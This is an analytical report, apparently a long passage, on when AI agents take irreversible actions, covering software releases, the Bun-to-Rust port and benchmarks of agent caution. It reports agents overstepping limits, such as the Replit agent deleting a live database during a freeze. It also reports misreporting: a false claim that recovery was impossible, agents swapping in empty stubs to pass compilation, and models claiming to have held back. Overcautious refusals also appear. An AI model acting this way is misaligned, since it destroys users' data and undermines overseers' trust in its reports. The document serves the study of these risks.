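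Jabarian and Henkel cite research in which radiologists and fact-checkers gave AI predictions too little weight, and in which judges often overrode an algorithm's recommendations. The recruiters in their own study also gave interview scores less weight when the AI had done the interview. With other differences held constant, a score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by 10 percentage points after an interview by a recruiter and by about 7 after one by the AI. After AI interviews, recruiters relied more on the English test. But they received only a recording and a transcript from Anna, the AI interviewer, with no recommendation, so this is weak evidence about what they would do with a ranked list.

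A reviewer who disagrees with the software may also be wrong. Among the people the Fortune 500 company interviewed, those its recruiters had favored most were no more likely to be hired than the others, while both models' scores predicted hiring well. If those recruiters had overridden the models freely, the hiring rate would probably have fallen. Human review is more useful when the reviewer has information that the software lacks, as a manager does before dismissing someone.

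It also depends on which applications the reviewer sees. In the example with 1,000 applicants, a person who reviews the software's shortlist of 150 will never see the 200 applicants with a gap in their work history, however independent and careful that person is. The company could instead have someone read a random 50 of the 900 rejected applications without seeing the software's scores. At ten minutes each, that takes a little over eight hours, and about 11 of the 50 would have a gap. If the reader would have interviewed most of those 11, the company has good reason to doubt the rule, though it would still have to hire a few such applicants to find out whether the reader was right.

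## Software: work that stays reversible until release

Programming makes up the largest share of agents' tool calls, and a team can undo almost all of it until people outside the team start using the result. For example, a programmer can bring back last month's version of a program with a single command. An agent can therefore do valuable work for days while a person approves only a few steps.

### One change, from edit to release

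Suppose an agent changes an online shop so that it stores each customer's street, town and postcode separately instead of in one block of text. The agent works on a branch, a copy of the code that the live shop doesn't use, and Git keeps every version the agent commits. Tests run the new code on invented customers. If a test fails, the agent fixes the code or abandons the branch, and the shop has lost only some computing time. If the tests pass, someone merges the branch into the main version. Customers still see no change, and a further commit can reverse the merge.

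The risk starts when the company installs the new version on its live servers. In a staged release, only a small share of customers get it at first. A feature flag, a switch inside the program, lets the company turn the new code off without installing anything. The company can also roll back, or reinstall the previous version. Suppose an online shop takes 10,000 orders an hour and the new code garbles every address. If the team notices after an hour, a release to 1% of customers has spoiled about 100 orders instead of 10,000.

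Rolling back restores the program, but not everything the program did while it was running.

| What the new version did | After a rollback |
|---|---|
| Showed a broken page | The page works again |
| Overwrote the old addresses | The team needs a backup, which may lack the newest orders |
| Emailed customers the wrong delivery details | The shop can only send a correction |
| Sent out parcels | The parcels are on their way to the wrong addresses |

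The team can avoid losing the old addresses. Programmers often add the new fields first, keep the old block of text up to date alongside them for a few weeks, and delete it only when nothing uses it any more. But the shop can't do business without sending the emails and parcels.

A package, which is code that other programmers build into their own programs, is even harder to take back. In 2020, npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, adopted a rule that lets an owner withdraw a package within 72 hours of publishing it if no other package in the registry depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week. Nobody can reuse the withdrawn version number.

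Withdrawing a package doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded, and it can itself cause harm. In 2016 a programmer withdrew left-pad, an 11-line package, and many large projects failed to build until npm restored it. So owners who find a fault usually publish a corrected version, which compensates for the faulty one but doesn't recall the copies already downloaded.

### Porting Bun to Rust

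Bun runs JavaScript outside a web browser and has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines of source code from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Rust compiler rejects many of the memory mistakes that had been crashing Bun.

The port took 11 days in May 2026. Sumner ran about 50 workflows, each a loop in which some agents wrote code and others reviewed and corrected it. Up to 64 agents worked at once, and he was the only engineer supervising them. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The agents ran on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

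Sumner began with a small trial, in which agents translated three of the 1,448 files. The trial didn't show what would happen when many agents shared one copy of the code. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside everyone's uncommitted changes, another brought some back, and then an agent ran a command that discards uncommitted changes. Git can't restore work that nobody has committed, so this was a small case of an agent taking an irreversible action by accident. Sumner told the agents not to use those commands and later divided them among four separate copies of the code.

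Other mistakes were just as easy to recover from. When Sumner asked for code that would compile, the agents replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the agents stopped doing this within a few hours. Some tests used so much memory and disk space that instructions alone weren't enough, so he had the operating system enforce limits. The machine still crashed several times, which lost time but did no other harm.

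Two agents reviewed each change. They saw only the new code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. The strongest check was Bun's own test suite, which works with either version because it is written in a third language, TypeScript. On Linux it has more than 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port on 14 May, after every test had passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He had confirmed that the tests were really running, tried some commands by hand and read a lot of the code, though one person could hardly read all the million lines the change added.

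Sumner points out that merging the rewrite meant he was confident enough to commit to it, but not yet to release it. The last Zig version, 1.3.14, remained the official release, and users who wanted the Rust version had to choose an early-access channel called canary. After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of automated security review and ran 100 billion test inputs through Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. The parser tests led to about 15 fixes, which people reviewed.

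The port also introduced 19 known faults that the tests had missed, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves a certain kind of check out of release builds, along with any code inside it, while Zig always runs that code. One such check contained code needed by the feature that updates a web page as its programmer edits it, so the feature worked in test builds but sometimes failed in released ones. Another fault cut the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects reached the new limit.

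Many people were using the Rust version of Bun well before its official release, because Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has included it since 17 June. Willison found it there on 19 July, when Bun 1.4.0 was still in the canary channel, and concluded that it was running on millions of devices. Sumner says that startup became 10% faster on Linux and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. But if the port had corrupted files on those machines, Anthropic couldn't have restored them by going back to the Zig version, so the point of commitment for those users was the Claude Code update.

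The merge was easy to reverse on the first day, but each fix the team writes in Rust makes reversal harder, because somebody would have to redo that fix in Zig. Sumner writes that until recently, the choice of language was a one-way decision for a project like Bun. If a port takes 11 days and costs $165,000, a team can afford to reverse that choice, provided it has access to a capable enough model. Gergely's account of meeting Sumner, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, mentions that Fable was unavailable because of American export controls. A team that planned to port its code back with Fable would have had to wait.

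### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and recovered the data.

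The task didn't require the deletion. The agent could have tested the app on invented records, and it had no reason to touch the live ones during the freeze. It could reach them because Replit didn't yet separate the live database from the one used for development. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company would start separating the two databases automatically.

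The agent's false statement about the rollback could have done more damage than the command. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have rebuilt the database and let the old copy expire, making a recoverable loss permanent. An agent's claim that a loss is permanent therefore needs as much checking as its claim that an action is safe.

### How often agents hold back

One incident doesn't show how common such actions are. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. For example, one task ends with copying a file into an archive folder, and its pair adds an instruction to permanently delete everything in the documents folder, including the archive. An agent passes only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always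 acts or always refuses scores zero.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. In the 31 pairs about high-stakes actions, such as mass deletions, large transfers and public announcements, scores ranged from 6.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 53.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These scores don't measure how often the models deleted or transferred something without asking, because a model also fails a pair if it can't do the harmless task or stops without saying why. In 16 of the 31 pairs, the score depends only on the agent's final message, not its actions.

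The breakdown of all the tasks in which agents should have held back is more informative:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Refused or asked, and took no critical action | 59.9% |
| Took no critical action, but didn't explain why | 17.8% |
| Went ahead, which in some tasks only meant delivering a report | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then claimed to have held back | 2.6% |

Some of the failures were serious. Gemini 3 Flash carried out the mass deletion and reported success, although it had also deleted the archive it had just made. Another task was to transfer $5 million from a personal account. Three of the 17 models ordered the transfer, which failed only because the account held $4,825.33.

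The models were no more careful when a task would change something. Their final messages amounted to a refusal in 63% of those tasks and in 62% of the tasks that asked only for information. When the warning appeared only during the work, the agent had seen it and carried on in 74% of the failures.

Stricter instructions raised some models' scores but lowered another's. Liu and colleagues added a paragraph telling the agent to check each request and to refuse or ask if anything was wrong. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40.1% to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2% because it now held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have done.

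The test covered no models later than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones have come out since. Each model did each task only once in the main test, so small differences between models mean little.

AgentAbstain gives no credit for making a deletion reversible. An agent that saved a copy of the documents folder elsewhere, deleted the original and told the user where to find the copy would still fail, though the user would have lost nothing. In software, keeping a copy is often a better safeguard than asking first, because the files can be restored even if the agent misjudges the request or the user approves it without reading. A copy wouldn't help with the $5 million transfer, because the sender can't recover the money from a backup.

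### What the other kinds of work lack

Software stays reversible because it is easy to copy, Git records its earlier states, and few outsiders see a change before its release. Laboratory work and surgery mostly lack easy copying and records complete enough to restore an earlier state. Ginkgo could copy its design files but not an irreplaceable sample, and no surgeon can record a patient's tissue in enough detail to rebuild it. Simulators help by providing easily made, though inexact, copies to practise on.

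Messages, contracts and papers are as easy to copy and store as code, but they are useless until outsiders see them. A company can still release a new standard reply in stages by sending it to 1% of customers first. This doesn't work for a paper, because anyone can read it as soon as it is public.

An employer can also store every job application, but that doesn't keep the applicants available.

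## The cases compared: when irreversible work is also high-stakes

The table compares the seven kinds of work, with gallbladder removal as the example of a physical operation.

| Work | What people can rehearse | Act that commits | What remains after an attempted undo | When an error shows | Who commits today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory reactions | Layout and volumes, not yield | Dispensing | Wasted reagents | After about a day | Agent |
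| Gallbladder surgery | Nearly every movement | Latching a clip or cutting | A wound or a repaired duct | At once, or after days | Surgeon |
| Messages | Wording and facts | Delivery | What readers know and have done | Within minutes, months or never | Agent or person |
| Deals | The bargaining | Acceptance | The other side's rights | At delivery, or never | Agent for some routine deals |
| Publication | Drafts and proof checks | Posting | Copies, citations and beliefs | After a day to several years | Usually a person |
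| Hiring | Interviews and scoring | Rejection | An applicant who has moved on | Usually never | Software filters, people choose |
| Software | Almost everything | Release | Sent emails and downloaded copies | Within minutes to weeks | Usually a person |

Agents in Ginkgo's laboratory already take irreversible actions by themselves, and a mistake there costs a few dollars. Software already filters out job applicants, although its mistakes are hard to see. Surgeons still make the cuts in operations, where mistakes are serious and usually come to light. Companies therefore seem to decide what to automate partly by how visible the mistakes are, which is a poor guide to how much harm they do. Driverless taxis are an exception. Their mistakes can be serious and visible, but the software acts alone because nobody has time to approve each movement.

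### The cost of one act and the number that follow

An irreversible act is high-stakes if it can do serious harm by itself, or if many similar acts follow before anyone corrects the error. Christiano's ρ (the largest loss one decision can cause) measures the first, and his *k* (the number of decisions before retraining takes effect) measures the second. Here *k* also includes the decisions made before anyone notices the error.

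Both are small at Ginkgo, where a fault that ruined the whole of the largest round would waste only about $1,500 of ingredients.

In surgery, ρ is so large that even one error matters. If a robot cuts the wrong duct, retraining it overnight may protect later patients but doesn't help the one it injured. The many harmless movements in an operation don't lower ρ, because ρ is a maximum, not an average. The same is true of a driverless car, which makes thousands of trivial steering corrections for each one that could kill somebody.

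A wrong rejection does moderate harm. The customer service jobs in the Philippines paid up to $435 a month, so an applicant who spent two extra months out of work would lose up to $870. But an employer may never learn of the mistake, so *k* has no limit.

Retraining more often wouldn't solve this. In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano accepts that developers can't calculate the true effect of every decision, because some relevant facts take years to emerge. He aims for a system that does as well as an aligned one in expectation. In hiring, someone would therefore have to score a rejection without ever seeing how the applicant would have done the job.

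In the other cases, the stakes depend mainly on the specific act. A thank-you email to a stranger is strictly irreversible but usually does little harm, while a mistaken payment can ruin a small company before the bank returns it. Waghmare and Sufi therefore don't use their classes as a substitute for judging severity.

### One error in many copies

*k* counts decisions rather than days, so it grows with the number of agents running the same model. Surgeons in the United States remove about 2,050 gallbladders a day. Suppose robots with the same software did a tenth of these operations, and a fault made them cut the wrong duct in one operation out of 100. If the injury took five days to show, the robots would have done about 1,000 operations by then and injured about 10 patients. A surgeon with the same error rate who did two operations a day would have done 10 in that time and probably injured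 nobody.

Having many copies can also reveal rare errors sooner. A surgeon who makes a certain mistake once in 10,000 operations may retire before making it. The robots would do that many operations in seven weeks, and one update could then correct every robot. Copies are therefore most dangerous when an error takes a long time to show.

Small losses can add up in the same way. If 1,000 companies had chatbots with Air Canada's fault, and each chatbot misled one customer a day for 89 days, customers would lose about $58 million in total, though none would lose more than about $650.

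*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) cites a similar case in finance. The trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes in August 2012 when a dormant algorithm started running again. American regulators counted more than 4 million orders, so the average loss was about $115 per order. If the losses built up steadily, stopping the program after one minute would have limited them to about $10 million.

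Copies of one model can also increase the harm to one person. Suppose ten employers each have a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting an applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is about 6 in a million. If all ten use the same model with the same settings, the chance could be close to 30%. An applicant who could have recovered from one wrong rejection may have nowhere else to apply.

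### Trying a little first

Pilot batches and staged releases reduce *k* by limiting how many acts take place before the first results arrive. They suit laboratory plates, standard replies, routine purchases and software updates. But they catch only errors that are common enough to occur during the trial and become visible before it ends. A fault that affects 1 case in 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of occurring in a trial of 100 cases, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 3,000 cases.

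Some acts lose their value if one does only a small part of them. A surgeon can't clip a tenth of an artery. A scientist can show a paper to ten colleagues before publishing it, but people outside that group can't check it or build on it until they can read it.

Simulation makes an error less likely but doesn't change how much harm the error would do. It also doesn't reduce the value of the act, because the simulation ends before the act begins. How much it helps depends on where errors come from. The simulator for Google's laboratory agent detected that a row of pipette tips was too wide for its trough, but not that the dye was sinking to the bottom of the wells. In hiring, no simulator can reliably show how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

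### Holding the money or allowing a change of mind

Escrow works well for deals. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's payment, releases it to the seller after verified delivery, and otherwise refunds the buyer. This protects the buyer without letting them cancel at will, so the seller can safely turn away other customers. Collateral, which a party forfeits if it fails to perform, can strengthen a commitment, much as the $5,000 bet did for Schelling's house buyer.

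Both arrangements need an asset that a third party can hold and return. Nobody can hold a reader's memory or an applicant's availability in escrow. A mathematician could deposit a sealed proof to show who had it first, but nobody could check the proof until someone opened it.

A cooling-off period gives people time to notice a mistake and cancel. It would probably have caught the duplicate snowboard in Project Deal. It suits goods the seller can easily resell, but cancellations still cost money. If buyers cancel one deal in ten and each cancellation costs the seller $18, the seller has to charge $2 more on each of the other nine to break even.

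In bargaining, a right to cancel can make a commitment worthless. In the earlier example, the buyer who couldn't pay more than 65 gained 35. If he could freely drop this limit after two weeks, a patient seller could wait, and they might settle at 80, leaving him a gain of only 20. A threat to walk away has the same weakness if the other side knows that the agent can come back the next morning.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns against treating cancellation windows, message retraction and saved copies as the same kind of protection. Cancelling a tool call, for example, doesn't remove data that somebody has already copied. A company has to decide which consequence to prevent before it chooses a safeguard.

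### Charging an agent for risk

*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) proposes charging agents a toll for acts with outside effects. The toll is the risk of the act minus the risk of a safe alternative that the contract fixes in advance. The alternative to sending an email might be saving a draft, and the alternative to a trade might be a paper trade, which records the decision without buying anything.

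The agent starts with a risk budget, and software allows an action only if a cautious estimate of its risk fits within what is left. If the budget is 100 and each of four actions has an estimated risk of 30, the first three go ahead, leaving 10. The software then blocks the fourth, replaces it with the safe alternative, or asks a person. As long as the estimates aren't too low, the total risk of the allowed actions stays within the budget.

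Splitting a large act into small ones doesn't reduce the total toll, because each toll depends on what the agent has already done. Suppose the total toll for *E* dollars of refunds is *E*²/10,000. A single refund of $1,000 incurs a toll of 100. Ten refunds of $100 incur tolls of 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also total 100. An agent that repeats an error therefore incurs a larger toll each time.

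This works only if all the refunds count towards the same total. Ten agents with separate budgets would use just 1 unit each for the same refunds, or 10 altogether. A company can give its own agents a shared budget, but that doesn't help when copies of the same model make the same mistake at a thousand companies.

*Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) tests the idea on database changes, refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks. The reserve needed to release half of the agents' authority to act varied 22-fold across these settings. In a live database test, the system prevented losses with all three models when the budget was low, though the models differed in how persistently they proposed further actions after a refusal. This version charges no toll on refunds below a fixed cap, so another limit would be needed to stop a fault that issued thousands of small refunds.

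Chen considers commitments to outsiders the hardest acts to insure, because no reserve lets an agent cancel someone else's rights. The safe alternative is to ask a person. When work requires an irreversible act, most other safe alternatives remove its value, since a simulated trade earns no money and an unsent draft doesn't reach the customer. Chen accepts that tolls can lead an agent to refuse a job instead of finding a safer way to do it, and doesn't claim that tolls improve outcomes overall.

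### Why shared errors are hard to insure

Ordinary insurance allows the act and pays for any harm that results. It works better for losses that money can repair, such as a wrong fare, than for the loss of a tissue sample. It also depends on claims being roughly independent of each other.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of a $100,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation is about $1 million, so a reserve of $13 million will almost always be enough. If all the companies use one model, and there is a 1% chance that a fault affects them all, the expected cost is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion if the fault occurs.

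Insurers have noticed this problem. In The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb one loss of $400 million, but not a thousand or more claims caused by the same AI provider's mistake. Insurance Business' *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* reports a similar warning from the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which points out that natural disasters have clearer boundaries in place and time. A fault in a popular model could affect companies in many countries and industries at once.

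Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario, which is not a forecast, comes from a report that Kalinich co-wrote for AIUC, a company that insures AI agents. The people giving these warnings have a commercial interest in AI insurance, but that doesn't change the arithmetic of correlated claims.

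### Whether better models can take over

In *Metis AI*, Li argues that some work people do entirely on computers will resist automation no matter how good models become. One of the five reasons is "consequential irreversibility", which means that a digital action has legal, financial, reputational or institutional consequences that spread through human systems and that nobody can undo.

Li asks whether a task can require irreversible actions without having the other four characteristics: human relationships, vague norms, adaptive adversaries, and the need for a named person to take responsibility. Li's example is a single keystroke that executes a $500 million trade. Li considers all five characteristics lasting features of human institutions rather than limitations of current AI systems.

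*Metis AI* is a conceptual paper without data, and its task ratings are Li's own judgements. It leaves out physical work, such as laboratory experiments and surgery.

A better model can send fewer wrong messages, although Li is right that it can't make anyone forget one. If a wrong act costs $1 million, the average loss is $10,000 per act with a model that errs once in 100 acts and $100 with one that errs once in 10,000, even though the act is equally irreversible in both cases.

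Proving that a model is this reliable is harder. It takes about 30,000 independent acts without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 10,000. Waymo can collect that much evidence because most driving is harmless, but a company that makes three large acquisitions in a decade can't.

Li also draws on Arrow and Fisher, and on Dixit and Pindyck, to argue that systems that maximise expected value will commit too early. This is true of a system that ignores what it might learn by waiting, but option value is itself an expected value. In the earlier gamble, acting at once was worth 20 and waiting for the news was worth 60, so a system that accounted for the news would wait.

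The paper's classification of financial tasks also weakens the case against automating irreversible work. Li lists high-frequency market-making among the tasks AI does reliably, though those trades are as final as the $500 million trade. Each trade normally risks little, and the firm can usually see the result quickly. Irreversibility alone therefore doesn't prevent automation. Li's claim is more plausible for tasks that combine several of the five characteristics, such as choosing which students to admit.

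When a task can't be divided and no compensation is adequate, an agent can still prepare the work and leave the last step to a person. Li doubts that this works, because reviewers tend to accept what the software recommends. The experiment in which people followed biased hiring recommendations supports that concern. Li would have a person lead the work from the start, with AI supplying analysis and drafts.

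But reviewers don't always have to redo the whole judgement. For example, a buyer can check a price copied directly from the seller's message without redoing the negotiation. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) propose that before any binding commitment the user hasn't specifically approved, an agent should pause, explain the consequences and ask for approval. They want company policy, not the model's reading of a request, to decide which tools trigger this pause.

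In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, the safeguards blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and scored 75% to 92% for usability when the agent was authorised to act. Suppose 100 of 10,000 actions are hazardous, and the safeguards stop 90% of those and 20% of the rest. A reviewer would then see 2,070 stopped actions, of which 90 are hazardous, and would never see the other 10 hazardous actions. A reviewer who finds a real problem in only one of every 23 cases will probably start approving requests too quickly. Pausing for review is more useful if companies reserve it for a few acts with a large ρ.

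### Measuring how revisable a task is

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. They agree with Li that irreversibility limits even the best planner, but propose changing the agent's tools.

The measure is the share of a task's available tools that either change nothing in the outside world or have effects the agent can exactly undo. The paper also calls this share ρ, so this section uses *r* instead. If an agent planning a party has 12 tools, and 9 of them only search or edit drafts, *r* is 0.75. The other three might send invitations, book a venue and pay a deposit.

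Zhai and colleagues tested agents on planning an event, arranging travel and publishing a report, all with simulated tools. In one run, the agent had already sent a proposal for an indoor dinner when the user asked for an outdoor barbecue instead. Their method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request, compensates for it and plans again from there. Across the main tests, this method scored about the same for quality as starting over (3.07 versus 3.17 out of 5), but discarded less than one completed step on average, compared with more than 11.

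An agent that knew about the change from the beginning did better, scoring 3.79. The table shows how far the method fell short of that agent at each value of *r*.

| *r* | Quality when the agent knew from the start | Quality with the method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 3.89 | 3.70 | 0.19 |
| 0.75 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 0.77 |
| 0.50 | 3.52 | 2.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | 3.36 | 2.92 | 0.44 |

The gap is smallest when the agent can undo everything, as Zhai and colleagues expected, but it doesn't keep growing as *r* falls. In the text, they report a gap of 0.87 at the lowest *r*, which doesn't match the scores in their table.

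A bigger problem is that *r* counts tools, not how often the agent uses them or how much harm a mistake would do. A coding agent with one tool for editing and another for releasing software has an *r* of 0.5, even if it makes 1,000 edits for each release. A surgical robot with tools for grasping, moving, clipping and cutting would also score 0.5. Zhai and colleagues claim that an agent taking *n* steps should expect at least (1 − *r*)*n* acts with unavoidable losses if the user changes the request. For the coding agent, that means at least about 500 such acts in 1,001 steps, even though it made only one release.

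The measure is more useful for designing tools than for judging stakes. A company can raise *r* by adding a way to cancel a booking, or leave *r* unchanged and schedule the binding steps last. In another simulation, with a scripted stand-in for the language model, a change that arrived before the first binding step wasted no completed work. When the change arrived after the last one, every method produced results of about the same quality, and even starting again didn't allow a full recovery.

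## How large a share of agent work is irreversible

Suppose an agent does four tasks. Three are tidying internal spreadsheets, each of which takes 100 tool calls and is worth $50 to the company. The fourth is emailing a customer a price they asked for, which takes 20 calls and is worth $250. Only sending the email is irreversible. That is 1 of 320 calls (0.3%), but the task that depends on it is 1 of 4 (25%) and accounts for $250 of the $400 total value (62.5%).

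Each of these percentages fairly measures how much of the agent's work was irreversible. The share of steps is the easiest to measure, and Anthropic has published a figure for it. Converting that figure into a share of tasks requires knowing how long tasks are and how the irreversible steps are spread among them. The evidence on the share of value is much weaker, because it comes from studies of occupations and working hours that were designed for other purposes.

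### Anthropic's count of tool calls

The figure for steps comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Claude classified each call, using the developer's instructions and the conversation as context, and judged 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible.

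Because the sample is large, chance alone would move the result by only about 0.02 percentage points. Classification errors matter far more, because irreversible calls are rare. If Claude wrongly labelled 1 in 200 reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would account for 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points, and the true share would be about 0.3%. If it made no such mistakes but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the classifications against internal data where possible, but for privacy reasons its researchers couldn't read customers' calls.

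The result also depends on what counts as irreversible. Anthropic gives an email to a customer as an example and leaves the precise definition to an appendix. Waghmare and Sufi's scheme puts such an email in class R4, but other calls in the sample are harder to classify. One group of calls retrieved patients' medical records and displayed them to users who asked. Showing a record to the wrong person can't be undone, even though the call appears only to read data. The count would also be higher if it included every compensable action, such as a refund or a cancellable booking, rather than only those in R4.

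A tool call is also an uneven unit of work. An agent may email 1,000 customers in one call if it writes a short program, but it may need 1,000 calls if it uses an email tool.

Because Anthropic sampled calls and not deployments, long workflows count for more than short ones. Suppose a coding agent makes 200 calls, one of which releases its work, and a support agent makes 4 calls, one of which replies to a customer. Two of the 204 calls, or about 1%, are irreversible. But the irreversible share is 0.5% for the coding agent and 25% for the support agent, an average of nearly 13%. The 0.8% therefore describes a typical call much better than a typical use of an agent.

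Software engineering made up nearly 50% of the calls, and most of that work is reversible until release. No other field made up more than a few percent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* overstates software's dominance, since slightly more than half of the calls were in other fields. Even if none of the software calls were irreversible, only about 1.6% of the other calls would be.

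The average could change a lot with the mix of work. If 0.2% of software calls and 1.4% of other calls are irreversible, an even split gives an average of 0.8%. If adding only coding calls raised software's share to 90%, the average would drop to about 0.3%, even though agents would be taking as many irreversible actions outside software as before. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, Anthropic reports that the proportion of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

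Some of the calls in the February sample were probably tests. Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade that Claude ordered went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security exercises. An email sent in a test reaches nobody, so counting it as irreversible would make the share too high. The sample also covers only one company's models, between late 2025 and early 2026.

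About 73% of the calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. If the same were true of irreversible calls, about 0.2% of all calls, or roughly 2,200 in the sample, would be irreversible actions with nobody involved. The real number could be lower if companies review irreversible calls more often than others. It could also be higher, because Claude sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when nobody was involved.

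### Tools available to agents

In the registry that accompanies *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi rate 536 tools from 20 servers. They put 115 (21.5%) in R4, 333 in R0 (no outside effect), and the remaining 88 in between.

The registry's 21.5% is about 27 times Anthropic's 0.8%, but the two figures are compatible because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. The measure that Zhai and colleagues propose also counts tools this way.

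The registry also rates a tool by the most serious thing it can do, unless a specific rule covers a harmless use. A database tool that can look up and delete records therefore starts with the rating for deletion, even if agents mostly use it for lookups. This raises the share in R4. But of the human reviewer's 148 ratings, 67 were more serious than the draft's and 6 were less serious. Waghmare and Sufi describe their counts as draft judgements, not measured rates of irreversible behaviour.

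*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) surveys a much larger set of 177,436 public tools that developers had released by February 2026. The tools come from servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. A Claude model sorted them into tools that read data (perception), tools that analyse it (reasoning), and tools that directly change something outside the agent (action). Human experts who checked samples agreed with this sorting 81% of the time.

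Action tools made up 36% of all the tools, close to the 38% of Waghmare and Sufi's registry that falls outside R0. Action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

The 65% includes reversible actions, so it doesn't measure how much agent work is irreversible. Editing a file counts as an action, for example, even though a saved copy can restore the old version. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. A browser tool counts as an action tool whether the agent uses it to open a menu or to buy a plane ticket. Stein suggests that future surveys could classify actions by how reversible they are.

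Downloads are also a poor substitute for tool calls, because a company may install a tool once and then never use it or use it a million times. Stein had download figures for servers with 42,498 of the tools, about a quarter of the total, and assumed that each download meant one use of every tool on the server. Software servers made up 90% of these downloads, far more than software's share of Anthropic's tool calls. They made up about 80% of the uses counted by the registry Smithery, which suggests that the downloads overrepresent developers.

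The survey is better evidence of what agents are becoming able to do. The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. These counts don't measure how much money agents moved, but developers now have many more ready-made ways to let agents make payments.

### From steps to tasks

If each call has a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, the chance that a task of *n* calls contains at least one irreversible call is 1 − 0.992ⁿ. That is about 8% for a task of 10 calls, 33% for 50 calls and 55% for 100.

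The calls in a real run are not independent, because the task affects how many of them have outside effects. Summarising a report may not require contacting anyone, while inviting 30 guests to a party requires sending 30 invitations. Mohammadi (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, examined 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks and found that calls with outside effects were few, came late in a run, and depended mainly on the task.

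The share of tasks that contain an irreversible call can be higher or lower than it would be if such calls occurred independently. Suppose agents do 100 tasks of 100 calls each, and 80 of the 10,000 calls are irreversible. If the irreversible calls come five to a task, only 16 tasks contain any. If each is in a different task, for example as a final email or release, 80 tasks contain one.

| Calls per task | Tasks with an irreversible call, if they come in groups of five | If calls are independent | If no task has more than one |
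|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6% | 8% | 8% |
| 50 | 8% | 33% | 40% |
| 100 | 16% | 55% | 80% |

The last column is also an upper limit, because the number of tasks with an irreversible call can't exceed the number of such calls. If the average task in Anthropic's sample took 20 calls, at most 16% of the tasks contained an irreversible one. But Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate API calls into tasks, so nobody can work out the average task length from its data. Stein cites a survey in which 68% of the people deploying agents typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person intervened. Coding agents can run for much longer, as they did when porting Bun to Rust.

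An overall average also hides large differences between kinds of work. Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval policy to 1,209 recorded benchmark runs that contained no attack. The runs simulated ordinary office and customer service work and averaged about 7 calls each. The policy would have required approval for 1,904 of the 8,761 calls (22%), or about 1.6 per run. At least 119 runs needed no approval, so at most about 90% contained a call that did. With Anthropic's 0.8%, the same formula would give only about 5% for a task of 7 calls.

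The 22% covers a much broader category of actions than Anthropic's figure. It includes compensable actions such as refunds and bookings, and these benchmarks were designed to include tasks that change something. Even so, it shows that short service tasks can differ widely from an average dominated by long coding tasks. A company that runs a customer service agent should therefore count the irreversible steps in its own tasks, because the general 0.8% could badly mislead it.

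### Working hours and the last minute

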